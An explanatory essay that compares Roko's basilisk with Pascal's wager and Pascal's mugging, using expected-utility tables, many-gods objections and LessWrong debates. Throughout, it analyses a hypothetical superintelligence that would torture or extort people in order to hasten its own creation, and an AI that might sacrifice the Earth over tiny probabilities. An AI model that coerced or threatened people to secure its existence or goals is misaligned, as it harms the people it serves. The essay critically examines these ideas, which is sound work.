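# Roko's basilisk compared with Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

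## How the basilisk argument resembles Pascal's wager, and where it differs

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, that would punish people who knew it might one day exist and did not do all they could to bring it about. A user called Roko published it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Readers named it after the legendary basilisk, which kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument supposedly puts a person at risk. Most commenters on the blog rejected the argument, but it became well known elsewhere. The punishment reminds people of hell, and those who explain the argument to newcomers often call it a new version of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that it is prudent to live as a believer because the possible gain is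 infinite and the stake finite. Others call it a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens harm so great that it seems to outweigh the tiny probability that the threat is real.

If the comparison with Pascal's wager is right, the objections raised against the wager over some 350 years may also apply to the basilisk. How many of them apply depends on how closely the two arguments match.

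### Expected utility and Pascal's table

Both arguments rely on expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs $1 to play. The player receives $3 if a fair coin lands heads, for a net gain of $2, and loses the $1 if it lands tails. The expected value of playing is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1), or 50 cents. The expected value of not playing is zero, so under standard decision theory, the player should play.

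In *Pensées*, the notes he left unfinished when he died in 1662, Pascal treats religious belief as a bet of this kind. He does not try to prove that God exists, because he thinks reason cannot settle the question. Yet everyone has to live one way or the other: "you must wager. It is not optional." The usual modern presentation puts the two acts and two states of the world in a table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite values of any size.

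| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be finite utilities. Wagering for God has an expected utility of (∞ × p) + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has an expected utility of (f₂ × p) + f₃ × (1 − p), which is finite. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected utility even for someone who thinks God very unlikely, unless they give God a probability of exactly zero.

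### Infinite gain or hell

This table omits hell, although in popular accounts of the wager the unbeliever usually goes there. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, also puts "infinite punishment" in the cell for an unbeliever who turns out to be wrong. Pascal's own fragment is much less explicit. He lists "misery" among the things people shun, but his calculation sets a finite stake against "an infinity of an infinitely happy life to gain". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Hacking reads the misery as damnation and Michael Martin assigns it negative infinity, while Howard Sobel takes it to be finite. Pascal's remark that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect gives some support to Sobel's reading. *Wagering With and Without Pascal* (Anderson and Collette, 2018) also sets out the argument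 in terms of infinite reward alone.

Pascal had damnation in mind. In the neighbouring fragments, printed together in *Selections from Pascal's Pensées*, he warns the indifferent that they are "in peril of eternal woe" and tells anyone who dies without worshipping God that "you are lost". In one of them he asks who has more reason to fear hell, the person who ignores the question or the believer who hopes for salvation. But he also writes there that trying to put religion into people by force and threats produces terror instead. The wager's arithmetic does not need this fear, because one infinite reward is enough to outweigh every finite gain or loss.

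The basilisk argument does not centre on such a reward. It resembles the version of the wager that Saka tabulates, but relies entirely on the punishment. This departs from Pascal's text, though philosophers already use his name for arguments that appeal only to a possible disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes one such argument among the wager's descendants, a call to ban all recombinant DNA research because it had some chance, however small, of producing an unstoppable microbe.

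### What Roko argued

Roko's post "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", published on 23 July 2010, assumed many ideas that LessWrong readers had been discussing. The most important was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI pursue what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. The AI in the post is therefore the one its designers hoped to build.

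1. Suppose that people succeed in building a superintelligence that follows CEV. It prevents an enormous amount of suffering and death.
2. Each day of delay costs lives. *Roko's basilisk*, the article on the sceptics' site RationalWiki, gives the figure of more than 150,000 deaths a day. By its own values, then, the AI has reason to want to have existed sooner.
3. It would have existed sooner if people had given more money to reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
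4. People give more if they expect to suffer for giving less.
5. So the AI may have committed itself in advance to punishing everyone who knew about existential risk and gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income.

Roko suggested that the future might be one of "fun and plenty" for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for many of those who had worked on it, perhaps the less generous half. Roko granted that this would be unjust and called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian".

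No message can travel from the AI back to 2010, so step 5 depends on acausal blackmail, a threat that works only because the victim and the blackmailer can predict each other. The LessWrong wiki explains it with two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice has read the program, so if she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to leave him the money. Under causal decision theory, under which only an act's effects matter, Bob would not bother to punish her, because punishment could not change whether she had paid. Roko relied instead on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which agents take into account that their choices mirror one another. Whether a real AI would carry out the threat is also disputed.

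Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from the blog for about five years.

Pascal's wager needs only a table of payoffs, a probability above zero that God exists, and the rule that one should maximise expected utility. According to *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post on Freethought Blogs, the basilisk argument needs at least four premises that were unfamiliar to almost everyone outside LessWrong. The argument can fail at any of these premises, and each possible failure lowers the probability used to calculate expected utility.

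### The basilisk as a table

If we grant those premises, the argument fits a table much like Pascal's, with one more row because Roko's AI spares people who never knew about it. Let C be the cost of giving everything and H the harm of the punishment, both finite. Zero is the value of the life the person would otherwise have had in that state of the world.

| | A punishing AI comes to exist | No such AI exists |
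|---|---|---|
| Never heard of it | 0 | 0 |
| Heard, and refused to give everything | −H | 0 |
| Heard, and contributed everything | −C | −C |

Pascal tells his reader that everyone is already "embarked", whereas people enter the basilisk's wager by learning about it, so nobody looking at the table can choose the top row. They must choose between the lower two rows, and for someone who cares only about their own fate, contributing is better when p × H is greater than C. Suppose giving everything means a loss of 100 units and the punishment a loss of 1,000,000. If the probability of punishment for refusing is one in a thousand, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000, and this person should contribute. If it is one in a million, the expected loss is 1, and they should refuse.

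In both the basilisk argument and Pascal's wager, someone who doubts that a powerful being exists is supposed to act as though it does, because of what it would do to them or for them. This is the strongest similarity between the two. Neither argument offers any evidence that the being is real, and both leave out its possible rivals.

The stakes look different, though. Pascal insists that the believer benefits even if there is no God, because "you will thereby gain in this life" by becoming more honest, grateful and generous. Someone who contributes to building the basilisk ends up poorer whether or not it is ever built.

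### Belief and money

Pascal's imagined opponent accepts the calculation but protests that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Critics have raised the same objection ever since. Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it by pointing out that hardly anyone could sincerely believe that the sky is green, even if offered $1,000 to do so. Pascal answers that belief will follow if the opponent behaves like a believer, taking holy water and having masses said. Saka adds that people cannot become doctors by sheer will either, yet nobody concludes that choosing a medical career is impossible. Anderson and Collette discuss a more awkward objection, which they credit to Daniel Garber. If similar rituals would have produced belief in magic, the convert has grounds to suspect self-deception.

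The objection that people can't choose their beliefs doesn't apply to the basilisk, because it calls for money or work, and a person can donate while thinking the whole story very unlikely. Another objection to Pascal is that God might not care for believers who came to him out of self-interest. This doesn't apply to the basilisk either, since a donation made out of terror pays for as much research as one made out of love for humanity. The basilisk is therefore the more robust argument against these two objections.

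### Making the punisher more likely

In Pascal's wager, how a person bets has no effect on whether God exists. The ordinary expected-utility calculation depends on this kind of independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explicitly assumes that the states of the world do not depend on what the agent does. The basilisk argument violates this assumption because contributions are supposed to bring the AI about. Moving from the middle row of the table to the bottom row therefore also shifts probability into the left-hand column.

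This hardly matters to a purely selfish contributor, who is now exempt from the punishment. The added risk falls on everyone else who has heard the argument and kept some money back. Continuing with the invented figures, suppose there are 10,000 such people and one person's contribution raises the chance of a punishing AI by one in a million. The added expected harm to the others is 10,000 × 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 10,000 units, while the contributor avoids an expected 1,000. Someone who believed in the AI's benefits, which might be vast, would want to weigh them against the harm. But their reason to contribute would then be the benefits rather than the threat.

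In Roko's argument, people who give something but hold something back do worst, because they lose what they gave, make the AI that would punish them a little more likely, and still fall short of the 100 per cent it demands. In Pascal's wager, a lukewarm Christian may also be in trouble with God, but has not made God's existence any more probable.

Everyone could also escape the basilisk's threat by refusing to build the AI, since nothing would then exist to carry out the punishment. Pascal's unbelievers had no such option, because refusing the wager, even together, would not change the probability that God exists. Roko also wrote that reasoning about the threat and giving more because of it makes the AI "even more likely to want to punish you", since threats are worth making only against people who respond to them.

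### Finite harm

Roko does not say how long his "living hell" would last, and the argument works with a finite punishment if it is terrible enough, as the figures above show. Popular versions tend to make the punishment infinite. In The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, for instance, the AI punishes people "for eternity", which makes the story sound more like Pascal's wager but weakens the argument.

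Pascal's wager is weaker because its infinite reward undermines the expected-utility calculation meant to favor belief. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only on heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected utility as outright commitment. So does going out for a hamburger, if there is some small chance that the person will end up a believer anyway. Pascal's premises therefore fail to single out belief as the best act, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Antony Duff and Alan Hájek. Finite values avoid this problem. Anderson and Collette imagine an afterlife of 10,000 good years, for which tossing a coin is worth half as much as believing outright. Similarly, a person who tosses a coin over whether to contribute to the basilisk still faces half the expected harm of refusing.

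Because the basilisk argument doesn't rely on infinite stakes, its defender has to show that the chance of this AI, with this policy, is high enough for H to outweigh C. Pascal could tell a near-atheist that the odds made no difference. The contrast may be less sharp for Pascal himself than for the textbook wager. Anderson and Collette argue that in his larger project the evidence for Christianity comes before the bet, which makes infinite utility unnecessary and results in what they call "a boring wager".

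### Whether Roko was wagering at all

An older version of RationalWiki's article introduced the basilisk as "a futurist version of Pascal's wager" and as an argument people used to win support, or even donations, for certain ideas about AI. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, objects that this reverses Roko's reasoning. Roko held that if people built an AI of this kind, it would punish those who gave too little, and he concluded that nobody should build it. Someone who assumes the AI will be built concludes instead that punishment is coming and starts donating. In Bensinger's terms, commentators mistook "P implies Q" for "P; therefore Q", when someone who asserts the conditional may well be arguing against P.

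The discussion under the post supports him. One commenter said that threats of torture were more likely to raise a mob against the Singularity Institute, the organisation behind LessWrong, than to bring in donations. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks," and proposed replacing CEV with a goal that would rule out such threats against people working to reduce existential risk. Bensinger adds that the sites describing the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it as one. By 2021 *Roko's basilisk* used milder wording, saying that the basilisk "resembles" a futurist wager and that Roko's doubts about CEV were part of his motive for the post.

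This seems right as a correction about Roko, but it doesn't show that the wager reading is an invention. The post raises the possibility that a reader might "give even more" to escape punishment, which is the wagerer's inference, but rejects it because such a reader becomes a better target. The remedy in the post's title was also private, and it suits someone who expects to face the AI and wants to escape punishment with little sacrifice. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of a quantum universe, a person could buy a lottery ticket, firmly commit to donating any winnings, and count as having given a fortune in the branch where the ticket wins.

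Roko's preferred conclusion is also of limited use to an individual reader. A designer can decide against CEV, and a mob might conceivably stop a laboratory, but one person cannot prevent everyone else from building the AI. For that person, P keeps some probability whatever they do, and they still have to decide whether to pay. The problem is clearer in later versions where, as *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans* recounts, other people have replaced CEV with an AI whose goal depends simply on its own existence, so dropping CEV, as Roko recommended, gives no protection against it.

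## Why one possible punisher cannot be considered alone: the many-gods objection

In the eighteenth century, the French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed Pascal's wager with one remark: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." Philosophers call this the many-gods objection. Pascal considers one god and ignores others who would reward or punish differently. Roko's argument is open to the same objection, because its table has a column for one punishing AI but none for a possible rival that would punish people for helping the basilisk.

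### What a second god does to the wager

Diderot's imam objection defeats only part of Pascal's argument. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Craig Duncan sets up a table with two gods, one who saves only Christians and one who saves only Muslims. Neither god has a hell, and everyone who isn't saved ceases to exist. Christian and Muslim belief both have infinite expected utility, since each carries some chance of heaven, while unbelief has only a finite value. The calculation no longer favours either religion, but the atheist still ought to pick one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "ecumenical" response and credits a version of it to Jeff Jordan.

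An objector who wants to defend atheism therefore needs a god who prefers atheists. According to Duncan, Leslie Stephen seems to have been the first to use such a god against Pascal, in 1898, although David Hume had already suggested that a god who took offence at human folly would spare only the philosophical sceptics. In 1983 Michael Martin imagined a god who punishes exactly those people who wager for him. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober point out that the reward need not come from a god, since unknown laws of nature might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers (2019) take up this suggestion in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*.

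With a hell for everyone who chooses wrongly, the table becomes perfectly symmetrical.

| | Christian god | Muslim god | Atheists rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe Christianity | ∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Believe Islam | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ |
| Believe neither | −∞ | −∞ | ∞ |

Every act now has some chance of infinite gain and some chance of infinite loss, so its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. To see why, suppose ∞ − ∞ were 0. Since ∞ + 5 = ∞, subtracting ∞ from both sides would give 5 = 0.

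*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio, 2020) illustrates the problem with a coin that brings infinite happiness on heads and infinite misery on tails. Anyone would prefer a coin that lands heads nine times in ten to one that lands tails nine times in ten, but standard expected utility theory cannot rank them. Nor can it compare such a gamble with anything else, as Tarsney (2019) observes in *Exceeding Expectations*. So once the extra gods are included, the calculation no longer favors any option, including atheism.

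### Dismissing the invented gods

Hardly anyone has ever worshipped a god who rewards atheists, and Chen and Rubio propose calling such religions "Silly Theism". Many of Pascal's defenders would exclude these gods. Jordan appeals to tradition to do so, while Pasternack, in a paper also called *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, tries to exclude "cooked-up" gods using only the wager's own assumptions. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* (2020) defends a restriction that depends more on the person, under which some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion but one. A Jewish, a Christian and a Muslim Pascal would then each have his own wager.

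Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects this kind of defence. He thinks it is a mistake to rule out a possibility just because it is untraditional or invented. He adds that doing so wouldn't rescue Pascal anyway, because Buddhism and other sincerely held religions would remain.

An appeal to tradition cannot support the basilisk, whether or not it works for Christianity, because Roko invented the basilisk in 2010. A tradition requirement strict enough to exclude its invented rivals would also exclude the basilisk.

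### Backing the likeliest god

The other main defence accepts that rival gods are possible and compares their probabilities. Duncan imagines two lotteries, each with an urn of a million marbles, one of them white. A ticket for the first wins if any marble except the white one is drawn, and a ticket for the second wins only if the white one is drawn. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected utility, yet it would be absurd to be indifferent between them. Any change to decision theory that explains why the first ticket is better will also imply that a more likely god is a better bet than a less likely one.

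Jackson and Rogers offer one such repair. They assign each afterlife a finite amount of pleasure or pain per day, multiply it by the person's credence in that afterlife, and find the ratio that the options' values approach as the number of days grows. In their example, Peter gives atheism a credence of 0.5, Islam 0.03 and Christianity 0.01, with the rest spread over five other worldviews. Atheism is his best choice over a hundred years. Islam is his best choice over an unlimited time, because he considers no other exclusive religion with an endless afterlife more likely, and the two he considers equally likely have milder hells.

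Chen and Rubio get a similar result with surreal numbers, a number system in which half of an infinite quantity is smaller than the whole and subtracting one infinite quantity from another gives a definite answer. In their example, a person chooses among Zeus, Athena, Apollo and atheism, and the best choice depends on the person's credences. They conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but no longer gives Pascal's admirers what they want, a case for religion that holds whatever the evidence.

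Duncan replaces the infinite value of heaven with a finite one, as large as anyone likes. Christianity then beats unbelief if the Christian god is likelier than the atheists' god by more than a tiny margin, equal to the worldly stakes divided by the value of heaven. This defeats what he calls the ambitious form of the objection, in which any rival god with a probability above zero is enough to block the wager. He then revives the objection in a more modest form.

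Duncan argues that a morally perfect god is very unlikely to deny anyone salvation over an innocent belief, so the probability of either god is at most a small fraction of 1 per cent. He thinks scripture gives the Christian god a slight advantage, but that a god who provides too little evidence and rewards people for withholding belief is less unjust than one who provides too little and demands belief. Duncan thinks nobody can weigh these considerations finely enough to say which god is more probable. A Christian who finds the New Testament more convincing than he does will disagree.

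### The calculation for the basilisk

The finite version carries over directly. Let C again be the cost of complying and H the harm of the punishment. Let p₁ be the chance that some AI punishes a person who refuses, and p₂ the chance that some AI punishes a person who complies. Refusing has an expected utility of −p₁H. Complying has an expected utility of −C − p₂H, because the person certainly pays the cost and may suffer the punishment anyway. Complying is therefore better only if

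p₁ − p₂ > C/H.

Suppose the punishment (H) is a million times as bad as complying (C), and p₁ is one in a thousand. Complying is then the better choice whenever p₂ is below 0.000999. With no rivals, it reduces expected harm from punishment by 1,000C. If p₂ is 0.0009, the reduction is 100C, which is still far more than C. A rival nine-tenths as likely as the basilisk therefore removes most of the benefit of complying, but complying is still the better choice. Rivals defeat the argument only if they are at least about as likely as the basilisk, or if nobody can tell which is more likely.

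If p₁ and p₂ are equal, refusing is better, because complying means losing C without reducing the expected punishment. Pascal could have said that a tie favors belief, because he thought the believer's life went better even without God. The answer is less clear when we don't know which probability is larger. If every reason for thinking p₁ is larger has an equally good counterpart for p₂, it makes sense to treat them as equal and refuse. If the reasons are merely hard to weigh, the formula gives no answer, and the basilisk's defender has not yet given a reason to accept a loss that is certain.

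### Which rivals matter

LessWrong users have proposed many rivals to the basilisk, several of them in a thread from January 2026 or earlier, *Are there any extremely strong arguments that acausal …*. The person who started it, apparently a user called Horosphere, wanted one clear reason to dismiss acausal blackmail. One commenter imagined two AIs, A and B, that hate each other, with B torturing anyone who helped A. The person who started the thread associates this argument with a user called interstice. Another suggestion was that giving in to one threat invites others, so some AIs would have reason to punish people who give in. Other proposals included "angels" that reward people, an entity that punishes people for wasting time on the subject, and one that gives them coupons for free ice cream. A commenter replied to Pascal's mugging in the same way, arguing that the mugger might turn out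 to be malevolent.

These beings affect the calculation in different ways.

| Possible AI | Harms the person who refuses | Harms the person who complies | Effect on the case for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The basilisk | Yes | No | Strengthens it |
| A competitor that punishes everyone who did not help it | Yes | Yes | None |
| A competitor that punishes only the basilisk's helpers | No | Yes | Weakens it |
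| An AI that punishes people for giving in to threats | No | Yes | Weakens it |
| An AI that punishes people for thinking about the subject | Yes | Yes | None |

The competitor, B, gives people a reason to do nothing only if it spares those who do nothing. If B wants to exist as much as A does, it has the same motive to punish people who helped neither of them. As in the ecumenical response, someone who helps neither then faces both punishers, while someone who helps A faces only B.

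Jackson and Rogers discuss Homer Simpson's worry that every visit to the wrong church makes the right god "madder and madder". They answer that religions demand many of the same things, such as prayer and help for the poor, so a god would probably prefer a mistaken believer to someone who did not worship at all. A short LessWrong post, *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, considers a similar argument for AI, that every possible AI might benefit from a donation to AI research. But AIs may be competing for control of the same future, and a commenter in the longer thread objected that making one of them more likely makes another less likely.

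Rewards work like punishments with the sign reversed. If an AI would, with probability r, give people who refused the basilisk a reward worth R, then complying is worthwhile only if it avoids expected harm of at least C + rR. A reward counts against complying only if it is for refusing. One commenter said that an AI's offer of $2 million to write software for it would at least be considered, but if that AI wants the same work as the basilisk, its offer is another reason to comply.

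### Does an AI's interest in existing break the symmetry?

For any god who punishes unbelief, it is easy to imagine one who punishes belief, and without scripture or other evidence there may be no reason to think either more likely. Defenders of the basilisk reply that AIs are different because developers don't pick a mind at random from all possible minds. A commenter under the shorter post argued that developers build systems to do useful work, which most possible minds couldn't do. But the commenter concluded only that many-gods arguments "don't work automatically" for AI, since the small fraction of minds that people might build still includes an enormous number.

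The more specific reply relies on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different ends have reason to pursue some of the same means. J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a superintelligence that might want to calculate digits of π or to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. Creating an AI that pursues either goal, and creating it sooner, would usually advance that goal. The questioner in the thread therefore expected a future AI to favour people who had helped to create it, and thought an AI with the opposite preference much less likely.

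This breaks the symmetry between an AI that wants to have been created and one that wishes it had not been, but it doesn't establish that the AI would punish anyone. As one commenter put it, "That doesn't imply extortion." Once the AI exists, torturing people uses up resources, so it would do better if people expected the torture and it never carried it out. Another commenter argued that an AI starting from causal decision theory would gain by becoming an agent that keeps its threats and promises, but only those made after the change. Such an AI would have no reason to carry out a threat that people had imagined before it existed. The questioner answered that the AI might already have learned a different decision theory by the time it became superintelligent.

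An interest in existing also doesn't favor one AI over its competitors, because they all share it. The questioner suggested that AIs indifferent to human welfare might act as a bloc, since each would gain if people feared them. The commenter replied that such AIs probably differ from one another as much as they differ from AIs that care about people. If attempts to give AIs human values sometimes succeed, the AIs with human values might even be the largest single group, because the failed attempts would produce AIs with many unrelated goals. Powerful AIs might also agree to oppose threats in general, since threats tend to leave everyone worse off. The questioner feared that such an agreement would exclude humans, much as humans have no qualms about killing microbes with soap.

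Possible punishers might also want different conduct. Roko's AI demanded money for reducing existential risk. An AI that cared only about being built early might punish the same donation if it paid for caution and delay. Horosphere, who takes the threat seriously, has written that the basilisk would be a reason not to contribute to alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals people intend. Yet alignment is one of the main ways of reducing the risk Roko was worried about. Horosphere has also wondered whether a superintelligence would prefer its creators to build it in a less "parochial" way, more representative of what other evolved species might build, even if this took longer.

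The questioner's best answer to this uncertainty was an analogy with chess. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any person, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen. In the same way, a person might know roughly what a superintelligence wants without knowing its plans. The analogy is fair for predicting that a superintelligence would want to exist. It is weaker for predicting whether one would punish, because there are no agreed rules to reason from and, unlike with chess, nobody has past examples to learn from.

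One critic in the thread conceded that the comparison with Pascal's wager would no longer apply if people had good reason to expect an AI that punished those who had not helped it, because rival AIs would then be much less likely than that one. Even in that case, the critic advised refusing to comply, so that blackmail would succeed less often.

Nobody in the thread had evidence of that kind, and their estimates were far apart. The questioner thought that responding to the basilisk changed the chance of something significant happening by more than one in a thousand. A commenter listed the unlikely steps needed for an AI to reconstruct a dead person and find it worthwhile to torture them, and put the chance nearer one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. Even with no rival punishers, a punishment a million times as bad as complying would justify complying only if the chance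 were above one in a million. The questioner's figure is a thousand times that threshold, and the commenter's is a ten-thousandth of it. At the commenter's odds, the punishment would have to be more than ten billion times as bad as complying.

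## Whether the basilisk is a case of Pascal's mugging

The basilisk argument would work even at odds of one in ten billion if the punishment were bad enough. Pascal's mugging, a finite version of Pascal's wager, is a thought experiment about arguments that use enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. Yudkowsky introduced it in *Pascal's Mugging* in 2007, three years before Roko's post. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people.

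### Why the harm outgrows the improbability

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the arrow notation for writing very large numbers. One arrow means exponentiation, and each additional arrow means repeating the previous operation.

- 3^3 = 3 × 3 × 3 = 27
- 3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987
- 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of exponents 7,625,597,484,987 threes high

Writing out 3^^^3 in ordinary digits would take far more material than the universe contains. The mugger's number, 3^^^^3, has one more arrow and is vastly larger.

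Yudkowsky argues that being almost certain the mugger is lying isn't enough to dismiss the threat. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical version of the preference for simple explanations, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Describing magic powers from outside the universe takes a long program, so the mugger's story starts with a minute probability. But specifying the number of victims adds very little to the program's length. Suppose each further arrow adds ten bits. Going from 3^^3 victims to 3^^^3 then divides the probability by 1,024, while the death toll rises from about 7.6 trillion to a number too long for anyone to write out. Yudkowsky imagines a fraction written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by that fraction still leaves roughly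 3^^^^3.

Someone who maximises expected utility and values each life equally should therefore hand over the five dollars. Decision theorists call the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good or harm can outweigh any modest certainty "fanaticism". Yudkowsky wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, but he could not say which rule he was following instead. A person can dismiss the mugger without such a rule, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI programmed to maximise expected utility could not, and might sacrifice the Earth because of a minute difference between tiny probabilities.

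Yudkowsky posed Pascal's mugging as an unsolved problem, but the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk* cites it as a demonstration that it is irrational to let slight chances of huge consequences skew one's judgement. Calling the basilisk a mugging does not refute it unless we also have a reason to refuse the mugger.

### The mugger who promises a reward

In Nick Bostrom's version, a short dialogue from 2009, the mugger makes an offer instead of a threat. He has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal to hand over his wallet and promises to bring back twice its value the next day. Pascal declines because the man is probably lying. The mugger replies that if he has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of being honest, a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile, and he keeps raising the offer as Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability.

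*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a sequel, reuses the final figures. Pascal values his wallet at 1 unit, the same as one happy day, and puts the probability that the mugger is honest and has magical powers at one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected value of the offer is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100 units, so Pascal hands over the wallet and thinks he has a bargain. His friend Arnauld warns that at this rate he will lose his wallet again tomorrow, which Pascal calls good news.

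Arnauld then suggests that Pascal allow for his own mistakes, since nobody estimates a probability like 10⁻¹⁶ reliably. Suppose half of all muggers are honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and half with probability 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever his impression of a mugger, the average probability of honesty is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A mugger who seems to be the more honest kind might offer 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days, which looks like a 50 per cent profit but is worth only 0.75 units, so Pascal should refuse. One who seems to be the less honest kind must offer 1.5 × 10²⁰ days to look equally attractive, and that offer is worth over 7,500 units. Pascal should therefore refuse the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. Allowing for error changes how large an offer has to be, but some offer is always large enough.

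### The cures and their costs

A bounded utility function limits how good or bad any outcome can be. If nothing can be more than a trillion times as bad as losing five dollars, a mugger whose chance of telling the truth is below one in a trillion gets nothing, however large a number he names. The drawback is that extra lives count for almost nothing near the limits. Someone with such a function would barely prefer one enormous massacre to another with twice as many victims, and an immortal who had reached the upper limit would gain nothing from another good year.

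Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Roko himself defended a version of this in 2009, in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*. He wanted to show that paying to have his body frozen for later revival was not a Pascalian bet, and estimated its chance of success at about 23 per cent. His cutoff was about one in a thousand. He wrote that below it, no heaven or hell could be good or bad enough to matter to him. One commenter said that Roko had just admitted to being irrational. Another pointed out that people in nuclear safety reportedly count risks in "nanomelts", one-in-a-billion chances of a meltdown, and use them to decide which repairs to pay for.

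Whether a risk falls below any such limit also depends on how we describe it. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* gives the example of a 1 in 100 chance of existential catastrophe per century, which is the same as about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. If the limit lies between those two numbers, the danger counts when measured per century but not per minute. People can also cheat, as when *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse* imagines the physicist Enrico Fermi avoiding the question of nuclear weapons by making up a figure of one in ten thousand and declaring it too small to worry about.

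The economist Robin Hanson proposed a remedy in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. A random person who claims to control the fate of a vast number of people probably doesn't. The leverage penalty, a rule based on this idea, lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the number of people you could affect if it were true. If the chance of being able to affect 10ⁿ people is about 1 in 10ⁿ, the mugger gains nothing by adding victims, because each tenfold increase in their number makes his claim ten times less probable.

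Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that the penalty is too strong. Suppose the mugger claims power over 10¹⁰⁰ lives and then produces evidence that is 10²⁰ times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying. The penalised probability rises only from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻⁸⁰, and much stronger evidence would still leave it negligible. The same rule would require a scientist to reject a well-supported physical theory just because it implied that our actions affect an enormous number of people.

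Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post argued that the mugger might do the opposite, killing the people if he gets the money and sparing them if he doesn't. One compared paying him to avoiding the keys QWERTYUIOP in case typing them sets off a massacre in some other world. This is the counterpart of the rival punisher, but here the objection works only if the two possibilities balance almost perfectly. Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest tendency to do so is enough to favor paying. Even if the chance that the mugger's word makes a difference is only one divided by the square root of the number of victims, the expected number of deaths is still that square root.

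The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every treatment of tiny probabilities has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose someone is sure of one more happy year and can make a series of trades, each of which makes the prize ten times as long but reduces their chance of getting it by a hundredth of its current value. Every trade looks reasonable. After 2,000 trades, they have a chance of about one in 540 million of living for 10²⁰⁰⁰ years, and will almost certainly die at once. If each trade is an improvement and improvements add up, the last gamble is better than the certain year, which is fanaticism. To avoid this, a theory must either say that at some point a vastly greater prize does not justify a slightly greater risk, or deny that a series of improvements always leaves a person better off. Bounded utility and ignoring small chances both take the first option.

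### Why the basilisk is a poor mugger

Like Pascal's mugging, the basilisk involves a doubtful threat of a harm large enough to make up for the doubt, but the details of the two cases differ considerably.

| | Yudkowsky's mugger | Bostrom's mugger | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5 | A wallet | All disposable income |
| Stakes | The lives of 3^^^^3 strangers | 10¹⁸ happy days for Pascal | A "living hell" for the person who refuses |
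| Who names the stakes | The mugger | The mugger, after hearing Pascal's probability | The person under threat |
| Probability | Minute, with no figure given | 10⁻¹⁶ | About 1 in 500, by Roko's estimate |

A mugger can raise his figure when his victim doubts him, but nobody raises the basilisk's. The person under threat has to work out what the AI would do, and an honest attempt gives them no reason to keep increasing the figure. They may frighten themselves with longer and longer torments, but they also decide how likely each one is. They haven't heard a threat from the AI itself, so the commenter's point about people keeping their word doesn't apply. The argument about the AI's motives has to make the punishment believable on its own.

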